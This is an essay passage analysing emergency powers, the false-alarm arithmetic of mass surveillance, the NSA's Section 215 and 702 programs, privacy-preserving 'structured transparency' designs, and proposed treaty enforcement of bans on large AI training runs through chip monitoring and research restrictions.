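
The forecasters were right that the population would keep growing. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, to over 8 billion, and India's has more than doubled since the Emergency. But famines killed several million people in the 1970s, far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. India more than doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1976 with new seeds, fertilizer and irrigation. Indian women now have about two children each, mostly because of choices they made after the coercion had ended.

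As defenders of the forecasts can argue, the alarm may have helped by encouraging crop research and voluntary family planning, but that supports only those measures. Farmers adopted the new seeds without being forced, because the seeds produced more food.

One failed forecast doesn't mean that all such forecasts are wrong. In 1974 two chemists warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. They were right, and governments phased out the chemicals through a treaty and ordinary bans. Also, one attacker with an engineered pathogen might cause a sudden catastrophe, whereas population growth leaves time to correct mistakes.

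The population case is still a serious warning, because its mistakes would be easy to repeat. Experts projected a trend decades ahead, although people were already changing their behavior. Officials chose measures they could count, such as operations, and rewarded subordinates for the count. The people they coerced had little power to complain, and sterilized men usually could not regain their fertility when the forecast proved wrong. A government that detained people because of a forecast about pathogens or AI could release them later, but could not restore the years they had spent in detention.

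### Emergencies that ended

Histories of emergency powers tend to cover disasters more than emergencies that end quietly. In February 2022 Canada's government invoked its Emergencies Act against truckers and other protesters who were blocking central Ottawa and border crossings. Banks froze more than 200 accounts. The government revoked the emergency after nine days. The act required a public inquiry, which concluded that the invocation had been justified, but a federal judge ruled in January 2024 that it had been unreasonable. In both proceedings, officials had to defend their use of powers that had already ended.

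A legislature can stop even a president who intends to stay in control, as South Korea's did in December 2024. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. An order banned political activity, and Yoon sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly and the election commission. Crowds gathered, staff barricaded the doors with furniture, and some legislators climbed over a fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

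The constitution helped, because it obliges the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. He cannot veto that demand, so the Assembly had a power that the US Congress lost after *Chadha*. But the rule might not have worked if the soldiers had been more determined. The Israel Democracy Institute credits the public, parliamentary staff and "some hesitation within the security forces".

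The Assembly impeached Yoon eleven days after the attempt, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. In January 2026 a court sentenced Han Duck-soo, who had been his prime minister, to 23 years in prison for his role in it. In February the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life imprisonment, though prosecutors had asked for the death penalty.

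### Whether crises enlarge government for good

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises work like a ratchet, because a government expands to meet a crisis and afterward shrinks only part of the way back. Christopher Coyne, an economist who reviewed a book on catastrophic risks for the Independent Institute, uses the thesis to warn that a state might become an existential threat while claiming to prevent one.

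Higgs's American evidence shows that the federal government grew during the Second World War and then only partly shrank back. Federal spending rose from about 10 percent of the economy in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell to between 11 and 12 percent by 1948. Price controls and rationing ended within a few years of the war. But employers still deduct income tax from wages, a practice that became general in 1943. Far more people also paid the tax after the war than before it.

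The powers that governments used against people's liberty have a mixed record:

| Measure | How long it lasted | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstag Fire Decree | 12 years | Military defeat | Nothing |
| Japanese American internment | 4 years | Court ruling and the war's end | A legal precedent, until 2018 |
| India's Emergency | 21 months | An election | Stronger constitutional limits |
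| China's one-child policy | 35 years | Party decision | Looser limits on births |
| French emergency | 2 years | Parliament | Milder versions of the powers |
| US emergency tariffs | 1 year | Supreme Court | Replacement tariffs under another law |
| Canadian emergency | 9 days | The government | Almost nothing |
| South Korean martial law | 6 hours | The legislature | Nothing |

France and the dozens of American emergencies that presidents renew every year fit Higgs's thesis best. India and South Korea count against it, because India strengthened its constitutional limits after the Emergency and South Korea punished its president. The table lists well-known cases rather than a random sample, so it can't show how often the ratchet works, but it does show that voters, courts and legislatures can sometimes reverse it.

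Governments seem to keep a power longest when it affects few voters and needs no one else's approval to continue. Sterilization threatened millions of families who could vote, and they removed the government at the first opportunity. French confinement orders affect a small number of suspects, and most foreign sanctions hardly affect American voters. Surveillance might last for a different reason, since it can cover everybody without most people noticing.

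Lasting changes may also come from outside the emergency powers. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics. A government can hire more police and build new databases under ordinary law, and a sunset clause on the emergency doesn't apply to them. According to Lawfare, emergency powers have become routine in parts of Latin America. In November 2025, Peru declared a 60-day emergency over crime in several provinces, but crime, like the risk of an engineered pandemic, will last longer than that.

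## Whether mass surveillance finds the dangerous few and can be kept from abuse

Permanent surveillance is worth considering only if the police could use it to find dangerous people. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would have to search the world's population for a few thousand people intent on mass destruction. Because such people are so rare, most of those flagged by even very accurate software would be harmless.

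### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and software that monitors everybody flags 99 percent of the plotters and only 0.1 percent of innocent people. It would flag 7,920 plotters and miss 80, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people. A police officer who knows only that the software has flagged someone should put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 that the person is innocent.

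Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept a ratio of a hundred innocent people per plotter, but even that ratio requires a false-alarm rate near 0.01 percent, or one mistake for every 10,000 innocent people.

How much the false alarms matter depends on how the police respond. If an investigator can clear a suspect in ten hours, 40,000 full-time investigators, a small number for the whole world, could clear all 8 million in a year. Jailing the 8 million instead would increase the world's prison population by about 70 percent.

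However, the Panopticon would run continuously. If the software screened everyone again each day and its errors were independent, it would flag 8 million innocent people a day, and nearly a third of humanity at least once a year. Clearing everyone flagged would take more than 14 million investigators.

Combining tests helps a great deal if their mistakes are unrelated. The table assumes that every test is as accurate as the first:

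| Who counts as a suspect | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single test | 80 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| Anyone who fails either of two tests | 1 | 16 million | 2,000 |
| Anyone who fails both of two tests | 159 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Anyone who fails at least two of three tests | 2 | 24,000 | 3 |

Requiring two alarms clears almost all the innocent people but doubles the number of plotters who escape. A third test reduces both kinds of error. Even then the system catches 99.97 percent of plotters, short of the 99.9987 percent needed if a single successful plot would end civilization.

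In practice, different tests tend to be wrong about the same people. A virologist who orders dangerous DNA, reads about epidemics and works alone at night may fail every test because of her job. If the first test wrongly flags 8 million people and a tenth of them also fail the second, 800,000 innocent people remain, or about a hundred per plotter. A careful plotter who writes nothing down may also pass every test.

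Watching fewer people is often an easier way to reduce false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 people work with dangerous pathogens and ten of them are plotters. The original test would flag about 100 innocent people, or ten per plotter, because plotters are a hundred times more common in this group than in the general population. The same reasoning favors watching a small group such as AI researchers over watching everybody, provided the danger comes from that group.

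### Too few plotters to learn from

Nobody has a test for plotters that is nearly this accurate, and if somebody did, its accuracy would be hard to confirm. Credit card companies have huge numbers of confirmed frauds, so they can train software on them and measure how many it misses. In a 2006 paper for the Cato Institute, Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper argued that there is no comparable data on terrorism, because attacks are too rare and too different from one another.

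Suppose an agency has records of twenty people who tried to cause mass destruction, and its software correctly identifies all twenty. The software might still miss as many as 14 percent of plotters, since software with that miss rate would identify all twenty about one time in twenty. To be equally confident that it misses no more than 1 percent, the agency would need about 300 cases without a miss. For a miss rate of no more than one in 76,000, it would need about 228,000, far more than the 8,000 plotters in the example.

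These figures also hold only if future plotters resemble past ones. Software trained on data about Aum Shinrikyo might recognize wealthy cults with chemists and overlook a lonely graduate student.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the rate of missed plotters, because there are far more innocent people than plotters. The agency could therefore know quite precisely how many innocent people it was wrongly flagging and still have little idea how many plotters it was missing.

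Staged plots can partly fill the gap. A government could pay teams to buy equipment and behave as though they were preparing an attack, then count how many the system caught. Such exercises would expose gross failures, but the teams would act out plots that somebody had already imagined, and they might be less careful than people who expected to die or go to prison.

An American program suggests how badly untested detection can go. The Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on a program in which officers looked for terrorists at airports by watching passengers' behavior. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported little evidence that the method worked. The research it reviewed found that people judge deception from behavior about as well as chance, or slightly better. Software may detect signs that people miss,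 but its designers would still need real cases to test it against.

Jonas and Harper preferred to follow leads from known suspects. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA had learned that a future hijacker had entered the United States but did not alert the FBI in time. Better cooperation between the agencies might have helped more than collecting data on everyone else.

### What bulk telephone records achieved

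The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a form of mass surveillance that started from known suspects. From late 2001 it collected Americans' telephone records in bulk, at first on the president's authority and from 2006 under court orders based on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the program to the press in June 2013.

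Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, explained to Congress how the searches worked. He chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programs. One of 22 officials first had to find reasonable suspicion that a telephone number was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then look up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, and then repeat this for a third step. If each number leads to 75 new ones, the third step alone reaches about 420,000 numbers.

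The board, which had access to classified files, could not identify a single threat to the United States in which the program's records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had "arguably contributed" to identifying one unknown terrorism suspect, according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Are Even the Basaaly Moalin Claims Falling Apart Now?* (2014). He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

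New America, a Washington think tank, reviewed 225 terrorism cases and similarly found that the telephone records had no discernible effect on preventing attacks. The government's main success story was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver who had sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group.

Defenders of the program regarded it as insurance. Large attacks are rare, so seven years without a clear success doesn't prove that the records would never have helped. Officials could also use the records to reassure themselves that a foreign plot had no American accomplices. But the insurance argument could justify keeping almost any data forever. The NSA also had an easier task than the Panopticon would, because it started with a suspect's number, but telephone records contain much less information than cameras and microphones collect. The program's failure is therefore strong evidence against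 collecting telephone records in bulk, but weaker evidence against more intrusive systems.

The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The law let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly all of certain companies' records before there was any investigation. Medine reported no significant intentional misuse and blamed the program's violations of court rules on its complexity and size.

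Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, where the NSA could query them. The replacement program cost about $100 million over four years, and the board later found that it had led to one significant investigation. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

### Section 702 and its expiry date

The board judged Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more favorably. Under this 2008 provision, agencies choose particular foreigners abroad and require American companies to hand over those people's calls and messages. A special court approves the overall procedures each year, but not the individual targets. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That is about one in every 23,000 people in the world.

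The Washington Times (2023) reported that all five board members agreed in 2023 that the program was valuable. They had more doubts about the FBI's practice of searching the collected messages for Americans, who end up in the data when they communicate with a target. The government had not shown that these searches had "nearly as significant value" as the program as a whole, according to a passage quoted by Fortune (2023).

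The searches also led to abuse. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, quotes the board's finding that improper searches related to civil unrest "numbered in the tens of thousands" between November 2020 and December 2021. Another of its summaries lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to congressional campaigns.

Tighter rules seem to have helped. The FBI's count of its searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. A 2026 report by the board's staff found that such searches had helped stop several threats to lives and infrastructure, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. By then, the board had only one member. President Trump had pushed for its three Democrats to resign, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may well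 be right, but it would have been more convincing from a board with members from both parties.

Officials also point out that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The figure shows that officials use the information a lot, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the program has prevented. Still, the Section 702 program began with chosen targets and produced intelligence that even its critics valued, while the Section 215 program took in nearly everybody's calls and produced almost no intelligence.

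Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the expiry remain valid until they run out. The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

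Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want Congress to renew the law before newly elected members take their seats. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups are holding out for major reforms, chiefly a requirement that the FBI get a warrant before searching for an American. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill.

A sunset clause has thus forced a debate but has not so far stopped any surveillance. A president may also be able to get around one. Six days before the expiry, two Republican committee chairmen urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance that would fill the gap.

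### What surveillance does to innocent people

Even without wrongful arrests, surveillance could do harm if people changed their behavior because they knew about it. Researchers call this a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, in the months before and after Snowden's disclosures. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured the change, and the long-term trend turned from rising to falling.

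Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal and may help voters understand their government's policies. But Penney's study can't prove that fear of surveillance caused the decline in readership. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so some decline was likely anyway. Penney strengthened his case by showing that other groups of Wikipedia articles did not follow the same pattern.

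Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Searches fell most for terms that people rated as both personally sensitive and likely to get them into trouble with the government. A loss of interest in terrorism is less likely to explain this result, because the terms covered many other subjects.

The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had employed more informers with counties where it had employed fewer. Many years after the Stasi was gone, people from the more heavily monitored counties trusted others less, took less part in politics and earned less. Those people had known that a neighbor's report could ruin their careers, so surveillance in a democracy with working courts would probably do less lasting damage.

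These studies provide little evidence about people who wear cameras around their necks. The Wikipedia readers changed their behavior after learning of programs that almost certainly never affected them personally. A system that could question them aloud while they read would presumably have a larger effect, although people might get used to it.

A chilling effect might even make catastrophe more likely, because scientists who are afraid to search for information about dangerous pathogens will be slower to develop defenses.

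### Data collected for another purpose

A government may use surveillance for purposes other than the one people accepted it for. In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, a contact-tracing app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close together. Ministers promised officials would use the data only to trace infections. By January 2021, almost 80 percent of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job. That month the government admitted that police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal code. Police had already tried to use it in a murder case.

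The minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he had not thought of the criminal code when he made the promise. If so, nobody had planned for the police to use the data. The police already had a general power to demand evidence, and it also covered the new database.

After a public outcry, Singapore's parliament restricted police use of contact-tracing data to seven kinds of serious crime. This was an improvement on the criminal code but still broke the original promise. One argument for the new law is that a parent whose child had been kidnapped would want the police to have every clue. But people may be less willing to trust a government in the next epidemic, and contact tracing works only if most people take part.

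The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google designed in 2020 left much less data to misuse. Phones exchanged random codes and stored them locally. When someone tested positive, her phone published its own codes, and other phones checked for matches. Health officials never had a central list of who had met whom, so the police could not demand one. A real drawback was that officials also learned less about how the disease was spreading.

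### Structured transparency

Apple and Google's system is an example of structured transparency, an approach that Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues described in 2020. Systems designed this way are meant to let people learn only what they need for an agreed purpose. Similarly, an airport sniffer dog can detect explosives in a suitcase without showing anyone the owner's clothes.

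A bank robbery case shows how the technique might work for the police. In 2010 the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of rural banks in the American West. Agents obtained the numbers of more than 150,000 phones that had been near the banks and looked for any that had been near several of the robberies. They caught the robbers, but they also collected location data on thousands of people who had nothing to do with the crimes. A more careful search would have four steps.

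First, several parties would have to authorize a search. The telephone companies would keep the records encrypted, and a judge, a legislator, a privacy official and two others would each hold a share of the key. With a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three of the five could rebuild the key, while any two would learn nothing about it. The key is a point on a curve, and each holder knows one other point. Three points determine the curve, but infinitely many curves pass through two. If each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing to an improper search, the chance that at least three agree is less than 1 percent.

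Next, the holders would approve a precise rule, such as "phones that were near at least three of the robberies". Software would apply the rule and show the police only the matches. Nobody could browse the rest of the records out of curiosity or look up a former girlfriend.

Encrypted computation would then let the software compare the records without anybody reading them. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum devised a method for the robbery case in 2014. Several agencies each add a layer of encryption to every phone number on every list. The order of the layers doesn't matter, so a number that appears on three lists gets the same code on all three. The agencies can count the matching codes and decrypt only those.

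Finally, outsiders would audit the people running the system. Every search would be logged, and each log entry would include a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. Auditors could examine a random sample of searches, publish the totals and submit improper requests to see whether the key holders refused.

Apple came close to using all this on a large scale. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. An image could go on the list only if child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied it. Encryption would hide the results from Apple until an account had about 30 matches, and then a human reviewer would check them. Apple estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion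 per year.

That estimate depended on combining many tests. If software wrongly matches one photograph in a million, someone with 10,000 innocent photographs has about a 1 percent chance of a single false match and almost no chance of 30. Offenders often have large collections, so Apple could wait for 30 matches. A person building a weapon may do only one or two unusual things, so the police could not wait for that many signs before acting.

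Structured transparency also requires somebody to specify in advance what to look for. A designer can write down the DNA sequence of smallpox or the locations of four banks. But Bostrom's hardest case is a danger that someone has just discovered, which no list would include yet. Software that looked for anything suspicious would need to examine far more of people's lives, and its users would struggle to check whether it followed its rules.

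### A government that changes the rules

These designs protect people well against hackers, nosy employees and a single corrupt official. They also make secret misuse harder, because more people would have to take part. They offer much less protection against a government that openly changes the rules.

Critics of Apple's plan noticed at once that the software would match photographs against any list it was given, so a government could pass a law requiring Apple to add pictures of banned protests. Apple promised to refuse any such demand. It dropped the plan in December 2022, and later said that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

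A government can also weaken a safeguard by changing who runs it, even if the rules stay the same. Five key holders are a strong safeguard if they are independent, but not if one minister appoints all five. The American oversight board was independent enough to criticize Section 215 in 2014, but in 2025 a president reduced it to one member while the law that created it stayed in force.

Splitting access to data among key holders does not prevent abuse if they cooperate. In Germany, the Luca app recorded who had visited restaurants and bars during the pandemic, and a health office and the venue both had to take part before anyone could read the names. In late 2021, police in Mainz were investigating a man's fatal fall outside a pub. The health office pretended that there had been an infection, the pub released its records, and the police contacted 21 guests. German law prohibited this use,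 and the prosecutors apologized.

Defenders can answer that no safeguard, including courts and constitutions, survives a determined dictator, and that it is still worth making abuse slow and visible. This is a good reason to use structured transparency where a government will collect data anyway, but a much weaker reason to build universal surveillance, since a dictator who inherits the cameras can remove the encryption. Short retention periods and local storage are more durable protections because a new government cannot read records that no longer exist, though it could still start recording everyone from its first day in power.

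### When software does the watching

Until recently, mass surveillance needed many people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in a population of about 16 million, or roughly one employee or informer for every 60 inhabitants. Even so, it could listen to only a small part of what people said.

AI removes most of that limit. Suppose a person speaks and hears 30,000 words a day, or about 15 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. By 2025 some AI models could process a million tokens for ten cents. Analyzing everything a person said and heard would then cost about $1.50 a year, and covering all 8 billion people would cost about $12 billion. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more, and analyzing video more still.

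Low-cost AI analysis could reduce false alarms as well as increase surveillance. Unlike a keyword search, an AI model can read a suspicious message in context and recognize that the writer is a novelist. It could clear many of the 8 million innocent suspects before a human saw their names. But asking the same model three times is not like running three independent tests, because the model will tend to repeat its mistakes. AI analysis also doesn't supply the missing examples of real plotters.

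AI also lets a government do without many of the people who might have objected. Analysts can refuse an order, warn a journalist or work slowly. Congress ended the bulk telephone program after a contractor told the public about it. If a few dozen loyal officials could run the system, far fewer people would be able to resist or expose abuse.

Governments already have plenty of data to analyze. American agencies can buy personal information from commercial brokers without a warrant. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, warns that the government wants to use AI on both this information and messages collected under Section 702. Each purchase may be legal and fairly harmless by itself, but the combined data could show where a person sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

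In 2026 the question of who should limit such uses led to a court fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, which would leave the law, rather than a supplier, to set the limits. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared its products a supply-chain risk in March, and the department ordered their removal within 180 days. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation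 for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the security concern. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

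## Enforced bans on large AI training runs

A government that fears advanced AI could restrict the machines needed to build it instead of watching the population. Several writers propose banning large training runs, the computations in which developers build AI models from data. Although such a ban would target equipment, enforcing it could also involve watching people.

### Why control training instead of use

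Training a leading model takes far more hardware than running one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips most AI runs on, to train a model that a handful can then run. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

A finished model is easy to copy. It consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights, and those of the largest openly released models fit on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model existed, a government would have to watch every group of chips that could run it.

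Large stocks of chips are much easier to find than copies of a file. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Big data centers are also conspicuous. An H100, the Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

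### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, who belong to the same institute as Barnett, wrote out a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- A run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list.
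- Smaller runs need no permission.
- People may go on using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

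The main limit, 10^24 training operations, is strict. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high could be fatal.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training by making illegal runs slow. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data center with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in less than three hours, so it needs continuous monitoring rather than an annual inspection.

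Enforcement begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, a member country may take "protective actions", even against countries that never signed. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. The draft cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, which would make it easier to justify a strike over a run with another purpose.

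The governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Other countries that joined the agreement would have to obey rules they could not veto. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site would need the council's approval, so as drafted either country could block an inspection on its own soil. The two countries could still spy on each other, and would be expected to under the draft. An official finding that an American strike had been unnecessary would apparently need American consent.

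### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors first have to find the chips. They could use sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start monitoring the largest sites on the first day. The treaty text allows 120 days to bring in every group of chips above the limit, but Scher and colleagues' timetable gives the smallest groups two years. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and smuggled chips may have no accurate sales records.

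Inspectors would next have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model have to exchange data much faster than chips running one. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that allow use of existing models but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption, and repeat a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match.

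Future chips could automate some of the checking. A chip might report its location through a secure component and stop working if it couldn't, or it might periodically need a new license from several governments. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a version secure against a competent state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors on site. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

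This part of the scheme isn't very intrusive. The United States already stations inspectors in every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors present. A monitor that reveals only whether a data center is training a model is a good example of structured transparency. But the draft also allows for chips that the council can disable remotely. A government that gained sole control of such a switch could shut down a company for political reasons.

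### How a rule about machines reaches people

Limiting the number of operations in a training run does not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues therefore think a ban on large runs must also cover the research that would undermine it. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea."

Monitoring chips would miss much of this research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. To enforce the research ban, governments would have to watch the researchers.

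The treaty would forbid anyone to assist prohibited research, including by teaching or publishing it. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and international monitors could track where the researchers worked. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

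American law offers a partial precedent for restricting AI research. Since 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons has been legally secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict, because much of it is already public and many more people know how to do it.

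The number of people under suspicion depends on how widely the government looks. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. Millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number who matter, a tiny fraction of the 8 billion people Bostrom's Panopticon would monitor.

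### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to verify a research ban. He groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies, and ranks each group by a rough judgment of costs and benefits. The table instead arranges the main ones by how far they intrude on people, from least to most:

| What inspectors would do | Examples | Who would notice |
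|---|---|---|
| Invite people to come forward | Whistleblower channels, education, signed statements of compliance | Volunteers and company staff |
| Examine machines and products | Monitoring chip factories, testing models, reviewing the code used in training | Companies |
| Approve research | Registration of plans, review before publication | Researchers in sensitive fields |
| Watch people at work | Resident auditors, interviews, monitoring software, secured rooms without personal devices | The same researchers |
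| Watch people anywhere | Communications intelligence, searches, polygraphs, sting operations | Anyone under suspicion |

Scher doesn't recommend every mechanism on the list, and says some "might be undesirable upon further inspection." He warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For finding secret projects, he ranks whistleblowers first and polygraphs and stings last. But he ranks intelligence gathering second. Among twelve ways to check declared companies, he ranks monitoring software on employees' computers third, well ahead of asking the companies to keep records.

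Whistleblowing is a good place to start enforcing a ban because it doesn't require authorities to know whom to suspect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret AI project would probably involve many people, and those who feared the technology would have a reason to report it besides a reward.

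Polygraph screening could flag far more innocent researchers than guilty ones. Suppose 50,000 researchers take a polygraph test and 20 of them are secretly breaking the law. If the test catches 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags 10 percent of the innocent, it will flag 18 lawbreakers and about 5,000 innocent people. The US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that research had not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example, investigating everyone flagged would mean about 280 needless investigations for every useful one.

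If an existing model is good enough to do forbidden research itself, inspectors may need software that scans every request people send to it and every answer it gives. This monitoring could affect more people than any other enforcement method, including students and novelists as well as AI researchers. AI companies already scan for some kinds of misuse, but under a treaty they would have to prove to foreign inspectors that they were scanning everything.

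As companies automate research, enforcement may shift from monitoring people to monitoring software. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring people. But a government can't interview a program that someone has copied to a hidden computer.

### How quickly the limits would erode

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Barnett cites estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold. If the need falls by a factor *g* each year, a limit that has to fall by a factor *F* to give the same protection gets there in log *F* ÷ log *g* years. The table shows how long it takes for the ban on training to drop from 10^24 operations to 10^22, and for the limit on unmonitored chips to drop from sixteen to one:

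| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Training limit drops from 10^24 to 10^22 | Chip limit drops from 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 8 months |

At the threefold rate, in about four years sixteen unmonitored chips could do in a week what would take them two years today. To keep up, the government would have to ban runs that now need no permission. After two and a half years, it would also have to regulate ownership of a single H100, and some time later, ordinary gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

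The research ban is meant to prevent this. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, the threefold trend would take 42 years instead of 4.2 to bring the training limit down to 10^22. But progress might slow by much less than 90 percent, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. If it slowed only by half, the government would have about eight years.

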